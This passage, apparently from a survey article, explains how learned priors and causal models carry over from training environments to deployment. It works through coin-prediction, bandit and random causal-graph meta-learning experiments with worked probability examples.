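# How learned priors and causal knowledge carry over from training environments to deployment

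## Priors, causal models and changed conditions

An agent is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions, usually to obtain some reward. People train most agents in environments built for that purpose, such as tasks, games or simulators. Besides skill at those tasks, an agent acquires what amounts to a set of expectations about cause and effect. For example, an agent that has opened a thousand doors by turning the handle will tend to turn the handle on the next door too. It is an open question whether such expectations still serve the agent in deployment, when it is used outside its training environments. Statistics, psychology and the study of causation have each supplied some of the terms used to discuss this question.

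### Priors and inductive biases

A prior is what a learner expects before it sees evidence from the current situation. In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with insects. Suppose the mean lengths of insect species follow a bell curve centred on 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 2 cm. A biologist finds three specimens of a new species, measuring 16, 12 and 15 cm. Their average is 14.3 cm. Bayes' rule weighs each possible species mean by its prior probability and by how well it fits the data. It gives a lower estimate, about 13.8 cm, because species as large as 14.3 cm are uncommon.

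The correction helps only while the prior matches the world. On an island of giant insects, if the first specimen measured 25 cm, the same calculation would put the species mean at about 20.4 cm. Ten specimens averaging 25 cm would bring the estimate to 24.4 cm. A wrong prior therefore distorts the estimate most when evidence is scarce. Evidence can gradually correct this prior because it rules nothing out. If a prior gives some possibility zero probability, no amount of data can raise that probability.

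Inductive bias, a broader notion, is a learner's tendency to extrapolate in one way rather than another from the same limited data. A learner that has seen the strings a, aa and aaa might conclude that any number of a's is allowed, or that only these three strings are, and both conclusions fit the data. Some such preference is unavoidable because, according to *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), the no-free-lunch theorem implies that no learning algorithm is completely general-purpose. A prior probability distribution produces an inductive bias, but a neural network has one even if nobody has written down a distribution. A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same pattern detector at every position in an image, so it treats a cat on the left much like a cat on the right.

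### Seeing and setting

A causal model is a graph of what affects what, with probabilities attached, that predicts the results of interventions. In the version that Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, work with, arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable has a table of probabilities given its direct causes, or parents. Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

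P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = ∏ P(Vᵢ | parents of Vᵢ)

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X from outside. In the model, it replaces the table for X with the fixed value x and leaves every other table unchanged. A soft intervention replaces the table for X with a different table.

A small example shows why it matters whether one observes a value or sets it. Let Z be a hidden variable that equals 1 half the time. X and Y each copy Z with probability 0.9, independently of each other, and otherwise take the opposite value. If an observer sees X = 1, then Z = 1 with probability 0.9, so

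P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Now let someone else set X to 1 regardless of Z. X then carries no information about Z, which is still 1 half the time, so

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

A predictor that guesses Y from X is right 82% of the time in training but only 50% of the time afterwards, which is chance level, while its reported confidence stays at 82%. More training data would not have helped, because 82% was correct under the training conditions.

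The training data also give no sign of this problem. Suppose that X instead causes Y directly: X is 1 half the time, and Y copies it with probability 0.82. The observed frequencies of X and Y are exactly the same as before, but now setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.82. The causal structure is not identifiable from these observations, meaning that no number of them can determine it. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with storks, whose numbers are a reasonable predictor of human birth rates across European countries. We cannot tell from the correlation alone whether storks bring babies, babies attract storks, or something like economic development affects both. An agent that can set X itself could usually distinguish the two cases for X and Y within a few dozen trials, because setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1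 with probability 0.82 in one case and 0.5 in the other.

Causal models also need less revision when conditions change. Suppose that in deployment Z equals 1 nine times in ten. P(Y=1 | X=1) rises from 0.82 to about 0.89, although X and Y respond to Z just as they did before. An agent with the causal model has to revise only the frequency of Z. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, but altitude affects temperature in nearly the same way in both. The researchers hypothesize that small shifts usually alter only a few mechanisms, though a particular deployment may be an exception.

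### Which changes count as interventions

A distribution shift is a difference between training conditions and test or deployment conditions. Many shifts are interventions in the sense above, whether or not anybody intended them. Moving an object within an image, adding noise to a sensor and changing the starting state of a game each replace one or two mechanisms. Richens and Everitt use this correspondence to prove that an agent that can cope with a large enough set of such shifts must have learned a causal model.

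The new data may not reveal which intervention took place. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin that, after some alteration, lands heads three times in four. Someone may be turning over half of the tails or may have swapped in a biased coin, and either change would produce the same frequencies.

Other changes, such as the arrival of a new variable, fit the description badly. If the deployed system contains a new cause W of Y, no operation on X, Y and Z can represent its appearance. A modeller with hindsight can include W in the graph from the start, fixed at "off" throughout training, and treat its arrival as an intervention on W. This simplifies the mathematics, but the agent still has no experience from which to learn what W does.

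Selection, which is subtler, occurs when a case's values affect whether it enters the data. If we keep only the cases where X happened to be 1, X equals 1 throughout, just as it does under do(X=1). But Z then equals 1 in 90% of the cases and Y in 82%, while the intervention would have left both at 50%. Unlike setting an effect, filtering on it changes the distribution of its causes. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) proves that, for large classes of models, selection on a variable also shifts its observed causes, whereas a change in a hidden parent of that variable leaves those causes unchanged.

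Strictly speaking, interventions can still imitate selection, because mixtures of interventions can produce any distribution over a fixed set of variables, as Richens and Everitt note. In this example, setting X to 1 and separately making Z equal 1 nine times in ten would match the filtered data exactly. But this would be a false causal explanation of the data, because filtering changed neither variable's mechanism. The usual remedy is to add a node to the graph that represents whether a case was included. This is still too simple for experiments that select first and then intervene, such as a medical trial that enrols certain patients and then treats them. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) adds further nodes for the state of affairs before treatment. Selection is hard to avoid in designed environments, because someone decided which situations to include.

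### Two routes by which a prior enters an agent

A designer can specify a prior by hand, as a probability distribution, a system of rules or a constraint on the architecture. This lets anyone read the assumptions, but it is hard to know which assumptions to write. Binz and colleagues cite a model of how people learn mathematical functions. Its builders had to decide how often people expect each type of function, and chose 98.8% linear, 1.1% quadratic and 0.1% other non-linear functions. The model did well, but nobody knows how often such functions occur in life. The problem is worse for neural networks, because the distribution has to cover the network's weights. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) observe in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* that it is unclear which distribution over weights would express a given belief about a task.

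The alternative is to choose the training environments and let training produce the prior. The main technique is meta-learning, or learning to learn, which psychologists studied in animals long before engineers took it up. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (Wang, 2020) describes an early experiment in which monkeys saw a new pair of objects every six trials. Only one object in each pair brought a reward, regardless of its position. After many pairs, the monkeys had learned to pick at random on the first trial, then stay with that object if it brought a reward and switch if it did not. They had slowly learned how such problems work over hundreds of pairs, and could now learn which object to choose within a single trial.

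Meta-learning in neural networks has the same two levels. A slow outer loop adjusts the network's weights over many tasks. A fast inner loop runs within one episode, a single attempt at a single task, during which the weights stay fixed and the network's changing internal activity stores what has happened so far. In the insect example, a recurrent network (one that carries a state forward from each input to the next) reads the lengths of specimens from one species and predicts the length of the next specimen. The outer loop adjusts the weights to raise the average log-probability that the network assigns to the true next length, across many species. Binz and colleagues reproduce a 1975 theorem showing that the predictions that maximise this average are exactly those of Bayes' rule with the distribution of species as its prior. A network that trains well enough therefore approximates Bayesian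 inference under a prior learned from examples, so the designer does not have to specify the prior.

The theorem describes the best possible network. There is no general guarantee that training will find it, although Binz and colleagues report close approximations in practice. The theorem also concerns an average over the training tasks, so *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) limits its description of the method to new problems "in or near the training distribution".

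*Priors Matter* (2025) compares the two routes within one kind of game-playing agent. Replacing a hand-specified normal distribution over the weights with another standard distribution, the Laplace, improved the agent's scores, and a prior learned from environments unrelated to the test games improved them further. Agents whose assumptions about noise were also learned did markedly worse than those for which only the prior was learned.

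Researchers can also combine the routes by writing a prior down and generating training tasks from it. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) does this with formal languages, which are sets of strings that obey an abstract rule. McCoy and Griffiths specified by hand a prior that favoured rules with short descriptions, sampled languages from it, and meta-trained a network on them. In their variant of meta-learning, an outer loop sets the starting weights and an inner loop then updates them. On 56 languages absent from meta-training, the network learned from about as few examples as a Bayesian program with explicit rules, while an ordinary network needed roughly ten times as many. They concluded that they had controlled the network's bias by controlling the distribution of languages.

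Later work casts doubt on that last step. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) found that meta-training on one well-chosen language could help as much as meta-training on 5,000, and that the training languages did not need to favor simplicity. The benefit disappeared in a type of network that cannot readily count. They interpret this as evidence that meta-training supplied reusable parts such as counters, not the designers' preference for short rules. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) tested one of the original networks on strings made of n a's followed by n b's. After 1,000 training strings, with n no higher than 16, the network had a perfect score on the measure that McCoy and Griffiths used, which covers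 the 25 most common strings. It placed the end of the string correctly up to n = 38 but failed at every larger value tested, whereas the Bayesian program had learned the rule itself and would succeed for any n.

Part of this dispute is about whether a set of starting weights should be called a "prior". The failure on long strings matters more here, and it occurs whatever the weights are called. Training on tasks from a known distribution gives an agent some learned prior, which may agree with the designer's prior on common cases but differ from it on rare ones.

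### What might carry over, and how far

Training on the monkeys' task might also leave behind three different kinds of knowledge. The first is particular facts, such as that the red cube is rewarded. The second is expectations about structure, here that exactly one object in a pair is rewarded and that it stays the same for all six trials. The third is strategies for finding out which object is rewarded, here trying one and acting on the result. With a new pair of objects, the facts are useless, but the expectations and the strategy still apply. If the experimenter began to swap the rewarded object halfway through, the expectation of constancy would be false, and the strategy of testing once would fail because it depends on that expectation. A habit of retesting from time to time would still work.

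How severe a test is depends on where its tasks come from. The generator is the process that produces the training tasks, such as a program that builds game levels or the bell curve of insect species. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between tests on new samples from the same generator and tests on tasks from a different source. Procgen, a suite of games from OpenAI, is an example of the first kind. In its standard procedure, an agent trains on 200 levels of a game and is tested on the full range of levels that the same program can build. Moving a robot's controller from a simulator to a physical machine is an example of the second kind, because it changes the generator.

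An agent can fail the two tests for different reasons. If the generator is unchanged, a prior that matches it is still correct, so poor results on new samples mean that the agent has fitted the samples it saw or has not trained well enough. When the generator changes, training can succeed completely and still leave the agent with the wrong prior, like the biologist's on the island. Kirk and colleagues describe a common measure, the drop in reward from training tasks to test tasks, but warn against using it alone because an agent that acts at random shows no drop.

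The question for any experiment of this kind is then whether the facts, structural expectations or strategies from training still improved the agent's results, given what it trained on and exactly what changed at test. A second question is whether a designer's hand-written assumptions would have worked better.

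## Coin and slot-machine tasks: how training across tasks produces a prior

Coin tosses and slot machines are useful test cases because researchers can calculate the best possible behaviour exactly. They can then check whether a trained network has the prior that its training tasks should have produced, and compare that prior with one a designer might write down.

### From average loss to Bayes' rule

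In a simple example, a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 80% of the time, the other 20%. A network has to predict a series of tosses of one coin without being told which kind it is. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) describes the outer loop of training. In each round, the training program clears the network's memory, draws a coin from the bag, generates a sequence of tosses and changes the weights slightly to reduce the network's loss on that sequence.

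The loss on each toss is −log q, where q is the probability that the network gave to the outcome that occurred.

Of the training sequences that begin with a head, four in five come from coins of the 80% kind, so the next toss is heads in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. The network has had the same input in every case and can give only one prediction, and its average loss is lowest if that prediction is 0.68. Bayes' rule gives the same number. One head shifts the 50:50 prior to 80:20, and the prediction is the average of 0.8 and 0.2 with those weights. The network learns to match this calculation without anyone programming it, because coins that favour heads supply more of the sequences that begin with a head. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) call such training samples "implicitly filtered according to Bayes rule".

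The general argument has the same form. Let P(τ) be the frequency of task τ in training, and P(x | τ) the probability that it produces the sequence x. Across training, sequences then follow the mixture

ξ(x) = Σ P(τ) P(x | τ)

If the network assigns probability π(x) to each sequence, its expected loss splits into two parts:

E[−log π(x)] = E[−log ξ(x)] + D(ξ ‖ π)

Training cannot change the first part, which reflects the randomness of the data. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between ξ and π. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two agree, so reducing the loss pushes π towards ξ. The mixture predicts the next observation by

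ξ(next | past) = Σ P(τ | past) P(next | τ, past), where P(τ | past) ∝ P(past | τ) P(τ)

The training frequencies P(τ) serve as the prior in Bayes' rule, so whoever decides how often each kind of coin appears also chooses the prior, perhaps without meaning to.

The network needs memory for this, because without it the best it could do with this bag is predict 0.5 on every toss. The network also has to be large enough to represent the mixture. Ortega and colleagues also assume that the process behind the new data is one of those in the training set, which is the assumption that matters most for deployment.

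### Three heads in a row

The Beta distributions are a convenient family of priors over a coin's probability of heads, or bias. In Beta(α, β), the two numbers work like heads and tails already counted, so the prediction for the next toss is

(α + heads) / (α + β + tosses)

Suppose a network trains on coins from Beta(2, 2), which favours fairly balanced coins but includes some lopsided ones. If training succeeds, after three heads in three tosses it predicts another head with probability 5/7, or 0.714. A network trained on nearly fair coins, from Beta(20, 20), would predict 23/43, or 0.535. A designer who knows nothing about the coins might choose a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which gives 4/5, or 0.8.

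The best prediction depends on where the new coin comes from. Among coins from Beta(2, 2) that begin with three heads, 71.4% of the next tosses are heads. For these coins, the hand-specified prior's prediction of 0.8 has an average log loss about 0.02 nats per toss higher than a prediction of 0.714, while the prediction of 0.535 from the prior learned on the wrong bag has a loss about 0.07 nats higher. If the new coins' biases were uniformly distributed, the hand-specified prior would predict better than both networks.

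### Do trained networks reach the ideal?

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this on 14 tasks with known exact solutions. Ten were prediction tasks, involving coins, three-way outcomes and two kinds of continuous measurement. The three coin tasks differed only in their priors, which were Beta(1, 1), Beta(0.5, 0.5) and Beta(1, 5). The other four were two-armed bandits, which are slot machines with two levers whose average payouts the player does not know. In one of them, each lever's probability of paying out was drawn from a uniform distribution at the start of each 20-step episode and then stayed fixed. The player has to balance pulling the lever that looks better against learning more about the other. The exact solution to this problem uses Gittins indices.

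The researchers trained ten recurrent networks on each task, for ten million steps on prediction tasks and a hundred million on bandit tasks. They compared each network with the exact solution over 500 episodes. For prediction, they measured the divergence between the two sets of probabilities. For bandits, they compared rewards, because several policies can be equally good. The trained networks were virtually indistinguishable from the exact solution on both measures. Separate training runs started out differently but converged on the same behaviour. In the episodes shown, the networks continued to match the exact solution for ten steps beyond the length they had trained on. Networks that could see only a short window of recent steps did much worse.

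Two agents can behave alike but work differently inside, so Mikulik and colleagues also asked whether each agent could simulate the other. In the coin task, the exact agent has to store only two numbers, in effect the counts of heads and tails. They trained a small auxiliary network to translate the recurrent network's internal state into the exact agent's state. When they placed the exact agent in the translated state, its output almost exactly matched the original network's.

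The reverse translation was less accurate on some tasks. The paper's explanation is that the recurrent networks stored more than they needed. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the exact predictor in the same state, because the counts are equal, but may leave a recurrent network in two different states. The reverse translation cannot recover both states from the predictor's single state, whereas the forward translation only has to merge them. Similarity of outputs is stronger evidence than similarity of states, because even untrained networks often scored well on the latter. A random recurrent network tends to preserve its whole input history, from which an auxiliary network can recover the counts.

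Every test episode in this study came from the training distribution, so the results confirm that networks can acquire the right prior for that distribution. The tasks were also simple enough to solve exactly. For harder tasks, *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference* (Humplik, Galashov and colleagues, 2019) treats the task's identity as a hidden part of the environment's state. The best agent then acts on its current observation and its posterior over tasks. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, the hidden part is a causal graph. Since designers normally create the tasks, they can train part of the agent to predict a task's description from experience so far, and the agent doesn't need these descriptions at test time.

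Humplik and colleagues trained an agent on 100 tasks and tested it on 1,000 others. Strictly, training on 100 tasks rewards learning the prior that every task is one of those 100, which would be useless for the rest. In a target-search experiment, they narrowed the gap between training and test results by limiting the information that could pass through the part of the network that inferred the task.

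### Coins outside the training range

The Beta priors all give some probability to every bias between 0 and 1. Suppose instead that the training coins had biases spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and that the agent then meets a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The ideal prediction is a weighted average of the biases in the training range, so it can't rise above 0.6, however much the evidence changes the weights.

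| Prior | After 3 heads in 3 tosses | After 90 in 100 | After 900 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.800 | 0.892 | 0.899 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.714 | 0.885 | 0.898 |
| Beta(20, 20) | 0.535 | 0.786 | 0.885 |
| Uniform, 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.519 | 0.592 | 0.599 |

Beta(20, 20) is a poor prior for this coin, but the data correct it. The restricted prior produces growing confidence in the wrong answer, 0.6. Its extra loss, compared with a predictor given the coin's true bias, averages at least 0.23 per toss, however many tosses there are. Ortega and colleagues show that if the prior includes the true task among a list of possibilities, the total extra loss over any number of tosses is at most log(1/P), where P is the true task's prior probability. If P is 0.01, this bound is 4.6. The restricted predictor's expected total extra loss passes 4.6 within 21 tosses.

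This limit applies to the ideal predictor and might not hold for a real network. Even a coin with a bias of 0.6 has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of producing 90 or more heads in 100 tosses, so such sequences would almost never appear in training. The network's loss on them therefore has no noticeable effect on its weights, and the theory does not determine what it will predict after seeing one.

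A gap in the training set is harmless if the neighbouring tasks require the same behaviour. A network trained on coins with biases drawn from the whole range may never have encountered a bias of exactly 0.2137, but it will have trained on many close to it. Genewein and colleagues therefore limit the problem to "substantially" new tasks, which require behaviour unlike anything in the training mixture. They concede that these tasks are hard to identify for large commercial models, because nobody can write down the training distribution.

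Their experiments also show that training and deployment can be mismatched even when the new coins have biases covered in training. They trained two types of network on coins with uniformly distributed biases. With the weights fixed, they searched for a six-symbol prefix that would adapt the network to a new distribution of coins. When every new coin had a bias of 0.2, the best prefix, a sequence of arbitrary numerical vectors, gave optimal predictions and worked better than any real sequence of six tosses. When the new coins had a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, no prefix gave optimal predictions, and extending it to 25 symbols did not help. Evidence about a coin turns a uniform prior into a distribution with a single peak, but this task needs two peaks. Retraining the weights reached the optimum but permanently altered the original predictor.

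Language models also have a prior about coins, which nobody chose. According to *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), all the models tested were biased towards heads. Even when a prompt stated the coin's bias, models without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) tended to give heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, and larger models did no better. Changing such a prediction with examples requires knowing the prior. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) points out that a sequence with 70% heads is not always the best way to make a predictor imitate a 70% coin. With a Beta(20, 20) prior, for example, seven heads in ten tosses give a prediction of only 0.54, and it takes 27 heads in a row to reach 0.7.

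### What a wrong prior costs an agent that acts

A predictor receives the same data whatever it predicts. An agent that acts may never collect the evidence that would correct its prior, because it avoids the lever that the prior wrongly rates as poor. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, analyse the cost for Thompson sampling. At every step, this method draws one possible set of payouts from the current posterior and pulls the lever that is best in that draw. They prove that a wrong prior reduces the expected total reward by at most

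2H² × ε × B

Here H is the number of steps and B is the largest possible gap between the average payouts of the best and worst levers. The distance between the two priors, ε, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The proof shows that the wrong prior changes the choice at each step with an average probability of at most 2ε. Over H steps, the chance of a different history is therefore at most 2Hε, and a different history can lose at most B per step.

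With ten pulls, payouts between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2 points out of a possible 10. But a uniform prior on a single lever is already at a distance of about 0.19 from Beta(2, 2), which raises the bound to 38 points. That guarantees nothing, since only 10 points are available. The bound is useful when games are short and errors are small. It cannot be improved much in general, because Simchowitz and colleagues construct cases, with far more levers than pulls, in which the loss is close to H²ε/2.

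In their simulations, wrong priors that a designer might plausibly choose did worse than learned ones. One bandit had six levers in two groups of three, and payouts within a group were strongly correlated, so pulling one lever gave information about the other two in its group. The hand-specified prior treated all six levers as independent, with an average payout of zero. An agent that learned only the average payouts from earlier episodes soon did better than the agent with the hand-specified prior, but levelled off well below the agent that knew the true prior. An agent that also learned the correlations came close to the true-prior agent after 5,000 episodes of exploration. For bandits of this kind, the researchers' guarantee requires about four times as many training episodes to halve the error in the learned prior.

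Another of their bandits shows that a correct prior can be of limited use without a suitable strategy. It had 20 levers and 16 possible tasks, four of which made up 90% of cases. Some levers never paid the most but revealed which task the agent was in. Thompson sampling never pulled them, even with the correct prior, because it pulls only levers that might be the best. The knowledge gradient, a method that accounts for the value of information, pulled them immediately and did much better than every version of Thompson sampling.

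*Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (Zhou, Chen and Chen, 2025) extends the comparison to tasks in which actions affect later states. Its agents learn a normal distribution over the parameters that determine the value of each action. The method widens this distribution because an estimate from few tasks may be overconfident. If the designer already knows how the parameters vary together, the paper's guarantee for a learned prior becomes better than its guarantee for a broad hand-specified one after about H² tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms, where H is the number of steps per episode. If the agent has to learn this too, it takes about N²H² tasks, where N is the number of episodes per task. With five steps per episode and 20 episodes per task, these formulas give 25 and 10,000 tasks. In simulated recommendation problems, the learned priors nearly matched the true prior after a short period of exploration,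 even though the model's assumptions were partly wrong.

### A prior from unrelated games

In these bandit studies, the prior comes from tasks in the same family as the test. *Priors Matter* looked beyond this setting, comparing normal, Laplace and learned priors in a game-playing agent. The agent uses deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the future reward from each action. The Bayesian version keeps a distribution over the network's weights and samples from it to decide what to explore.

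To obtain the learned prior, the researchers trained ordinary Q-learning agents on environments from the Gymnax collection and recorded the agents' final weights. They held out the MinAtar games, which are simplified Atari games, for the test. Very large weights were more common than they would be under a normal distribution, so a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, fitted better. The learned prior was more flexible than either, with a separate 11-parameter curve for each layer of the network.

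The learned prior did better than the normal prior on these games, even though the researchers had tuned the agent's other settings for the normal prior. Part of this gain made up for a shortfall, because Bayesian agents with the normal prior had done worse than agents that ignored uncertainty and used only the best-fitting weights. The learned prior almost closed this gap in three games, but made little difference to the agents that ignored uncertainty.

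The prior that carried over was also very general. The curves describe how large the weights in each layer tend to be, and treat every weight as independent of the others. They cannot represent the rules of a particular game or what causes what in it. The experiment therefore supports learning the statistics of a network's weights rather than specifying them by hand, since designers have little basis for guessing them, but it does not test whether causal expectations transfer.

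### Training agents to respond to the unfamiliar

An ideal Bayesian agent chooses by expected reward in all situations, including those that its training did not cover. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with boxes of coloured marbles, each colour worth a certain reward. Suppose an agent knows nothing about blue marbles and considers rewards of −1, 0 and +1 equally likely. Their expected value is 0, so the agent is indifferent between a box of blue marbles and a box of marbles that it knows to be worth 0. Many people prefer the known box, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

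For the proposed remedy, the researchers first trained 20 networks separately on boxes of white, green and red marbles, worth 0, +1 and −1. The networks learned to give similar estimates for familiar boxes, but nothing in their training made their estimates similar for unfamiliar colours. A further network then learned to choose between boxes from the average and spread of the 20 networks' estimates, without seeing the marbles. Its training included blue marbles, which the 20 networks had not been trained on.

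The researchers then tested the networks with yellow marbles, which had not appeared in training. The 20 networks' outputs differed more as the number of yellow marbles rose. The combined agent avoided boxes with many yellow marbles if blue marbles had carried a penalty in training, and sought out such boxes if blue marbles had carried a reward. Similar agents in a small grid world treated new grey marbles the same way, although the cautious version also collected slightly fewer of the valuable green ones.

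The agent's caution is therefore a learned prior too. It comes from the reward that the experimenters assigned to blue marbles, and it helps only if new things in deployment tend to be bad in the same way. In the experiments, a single observation was also enough to reveal novelty, since each new marble had a new colour. A coin with a bias of 0.9 would be harder to detect, because each toss gives a familiar result and only the proportion of heads is unusual.

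## Random causal graphs: agents that learn how to find causes

The levers of a slot machine do not affect one another, so an agent that trains on them learns a prior about payouts but nothing about causes. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues instead trained a recurrent network on a different causal graph in every episode. They did not build in any notion of causation, but the network could earn a high reward only by predicting the effect of an intervention.

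### The task

Each graph has five nodes, which stand for variables. The generator puts the nodes in order and gives each of the ten possible arrows from an earlier node to a later one a weight of −1, 0 or 1, where 0 means no arrow. This allows 3¹⁰ = 59,049 graphs. A root (a node without parents) takes a random value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Every other node equals the weighted sum of its parents, plus noise with the same standard deviation. One root is always hidden from the agent, and it may affect several visible nodes.

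An episode has four information steps and a quiz step. At each information step, the agent picks one of the four visible nodes and then sees the values of all four. In the main version of the task, picking a node sets it to 5, far outside its usual range. At the quiz step, the environment sets a random visible node to −5 and shows the agent which one. The agent then picks a node and gets its value as a reward. Picking at random earns −1.25 on average, because one node in four is at −5 and the others average 0. An agent that only avoids the node at −5 earns about 0. To earn more, it has to work out which nodes the intervention will raise.

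The researchers drew 12 graphs at random and kept them out of training, along with every graph that differs from one of them only in how the nodes are labelled. This gave 408 test graphs. After training, they froze the network's weights and tested it on every test graph with each of the four possible quiz interventions, for 1,632 episodes in all.

### One graph, two answers

Suppose that the hidden node is H, that the visible node D has no connections, and that the other three visible nodes follow these rules:

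A = H + noise

B = −A + noise

C = −A − B + noise

In the quiz, the environment sets B to −5. An agent that knew only the correlations would treat this as an ordinary observation and infer that A is high, because B tends to be low when A is high. The variance of B is 0.03 and its covariance with A is −0.02, so the agent's best estimate of A would be (−0.02 / 0.03) × (−5), or about 3.3. It would then estimate C as about −3.3 + 5 = 1.7 and pick A.

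But the environment has set B, so B's value gives no information about A. A stays near 0, and C is about 0 + 5 = 5.

| Node | Expected value if B is observed at −5 | Expected value if B is set to −5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.3 | 0 |
| C | 1.7 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

The associative choice, A, earns about 0, while the causal choice, C, earns about 5.

### Observing, intervening and looking back

In the first experiment, the agent saw no interventions before the quiz. When it picked a node, the environment drew a sample from the undisturbed graph in which that node happened to equal 5. Dasgupta and colleagues compared the agent with a calculation that used the exact joint distribution of the variables and always made the best associative choice. The agent earned significantly more than this calculation, although it had only four samples. Its advantage came entirely from episodes in which the quiz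 node had a parent. Causal inference should produce this pattern, because observing a node and setting it have the same implications if nothing affects the node. Agents that saw only ordinary samples, without choosing a node to equal 5, did worse.

Observations alone often cannot reveal which way an arrow points, but data from this generator contain a clue. Suppose A causes B with a weight of 1 and both have noise of the same size. B averages 5 in samples where A equals 5, but A averages only 2.5 in samples where B equals 5, because noise in B accounts for the other half. An agent could learn this asymmetry over many episodes, though the experiment does not establish which clues the agents used.

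In the second experiment, picking a node actually set it to 5. The resulting agent did only slightly better overall than the best agent from the first experiment, and the difference could have been chance (p = 0.06). But it did clearly better when the hidden node affected both the quiz node and another visible node (p = 0.00001), a case in which observations alone are generally not enough.

The third experiment used counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different. The environment reused the noise from the last information step in the quiz. For example, if a node had been 0.1 higher than its parents implied, the same 0.1 would be added to it in the quiz. Knowing the noise helps mainly when several nodes tie for the highest expected value. Agents trained on this version earned more than those from the second experiment,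 but only in episodes with such ties, so they had apparently inferred the noise from the information step and applied it in the quiz.

In all three experiments, agents that chose their own nodes did significantly better than agents given random nodes. Dasgupta and colleagues describe the choices as "tailored", but a fixed routine of picking each node once would also explain the advantage. An agent given four random picks from four nodes reaches the quiz without having tested the relevant node in (3/4)⁴, or about 32%, of episodes.

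### Did the agents learn causal reasoning?

An agent can solve the second experiment without working out the graph. All the effects are linear, so setting a node to −5 has the opposite average effect to setting it to 5. In the example, setting B to 5 sends C to about −5. The agent only needs to remember which node fell furthest when it set the quiz node to 5, and pick that node. Dasgupta and colleagues used −5 in the quiz so that memorised results would be no help, but an agent can still use them by reversing the sign.

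The first experiment is better evidence because this rule would fail there. In samples where B happens to equal 5, A averages −3.3 and C averages −1.7, so an agent that reversed the signs would choose A, the associative choice. An agent that did better than the best associative choices must have used more than this rule.

The clues the agent used may still depend on the generator. The test graphs were new, but their size, weights, noise and intervention values were the same as in training, so in Kirk and colleagues' terms they were new samples from the same generator. An agent might rely, for example, on the rule that the effect takes the full value and the cause takes half. Suppose that in deployment B is the cause, with a standard deviation of 0.14, and A equals half of B plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.07. A and B then have the same joint distribution as when A caused B in training,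 so the agent would get the direction wrong however many observations it made. Setting B to 5 and seeing whether A moved would reveal the mistake, so the habit of experimenting would carry over better than the rule.

*Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers* (Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the same kind of dependence in a trained network. The network, which was not an agent, used observations of two variables, X and Y, to predict which caused the other. In one test, a linear model in which X causes Y produced exactly the same distribution as a non-linear model in which Y causes X. Networks trained on data from only one model learned to give that model's direction, so the choice of training data took the place of an explicit assumption. A network trained on equal amounts of data from both models did no better than chance.

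They also tested networks on mechanism types absent from training, such as non-linear effects after training on linear ones. The error rate was close to 50%, which is chance. Training on a mixture of mechanism types, with the same total number of datasets, reduced it to about 20% on both linear and non-linear data. A broader generator can therefore help, as long as models with different causes do not produce identical data.

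The supplement to *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* includes two harder versions of the task. One has quadratic effects, where a parent with value x contributes an amount proportional to x + x², which is 30 when x is 5 and 20 when x is −5. Both are positive, so the trick of reversing the sign no longer works, although picking the node that rose furthest often would. The other version has six nodes and about 14 million possible graphs. In both, agents that could intervene did better than those that could only observe, and agents that chose their interventions did better than those given random ones. The method therefore works with more than one generator, but the paper describes no test in which an agent trained on one kind of graph was moved to another.

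### Learning to experiment by imitation

Dasgupta and colleagues' agents learned from rewards for their own actions. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent could learn to experiment only by imitating records of an expert. The records included the expert's interventions and their results, so they contained more than correlations, even though the agent learning from them had not intervened itself.

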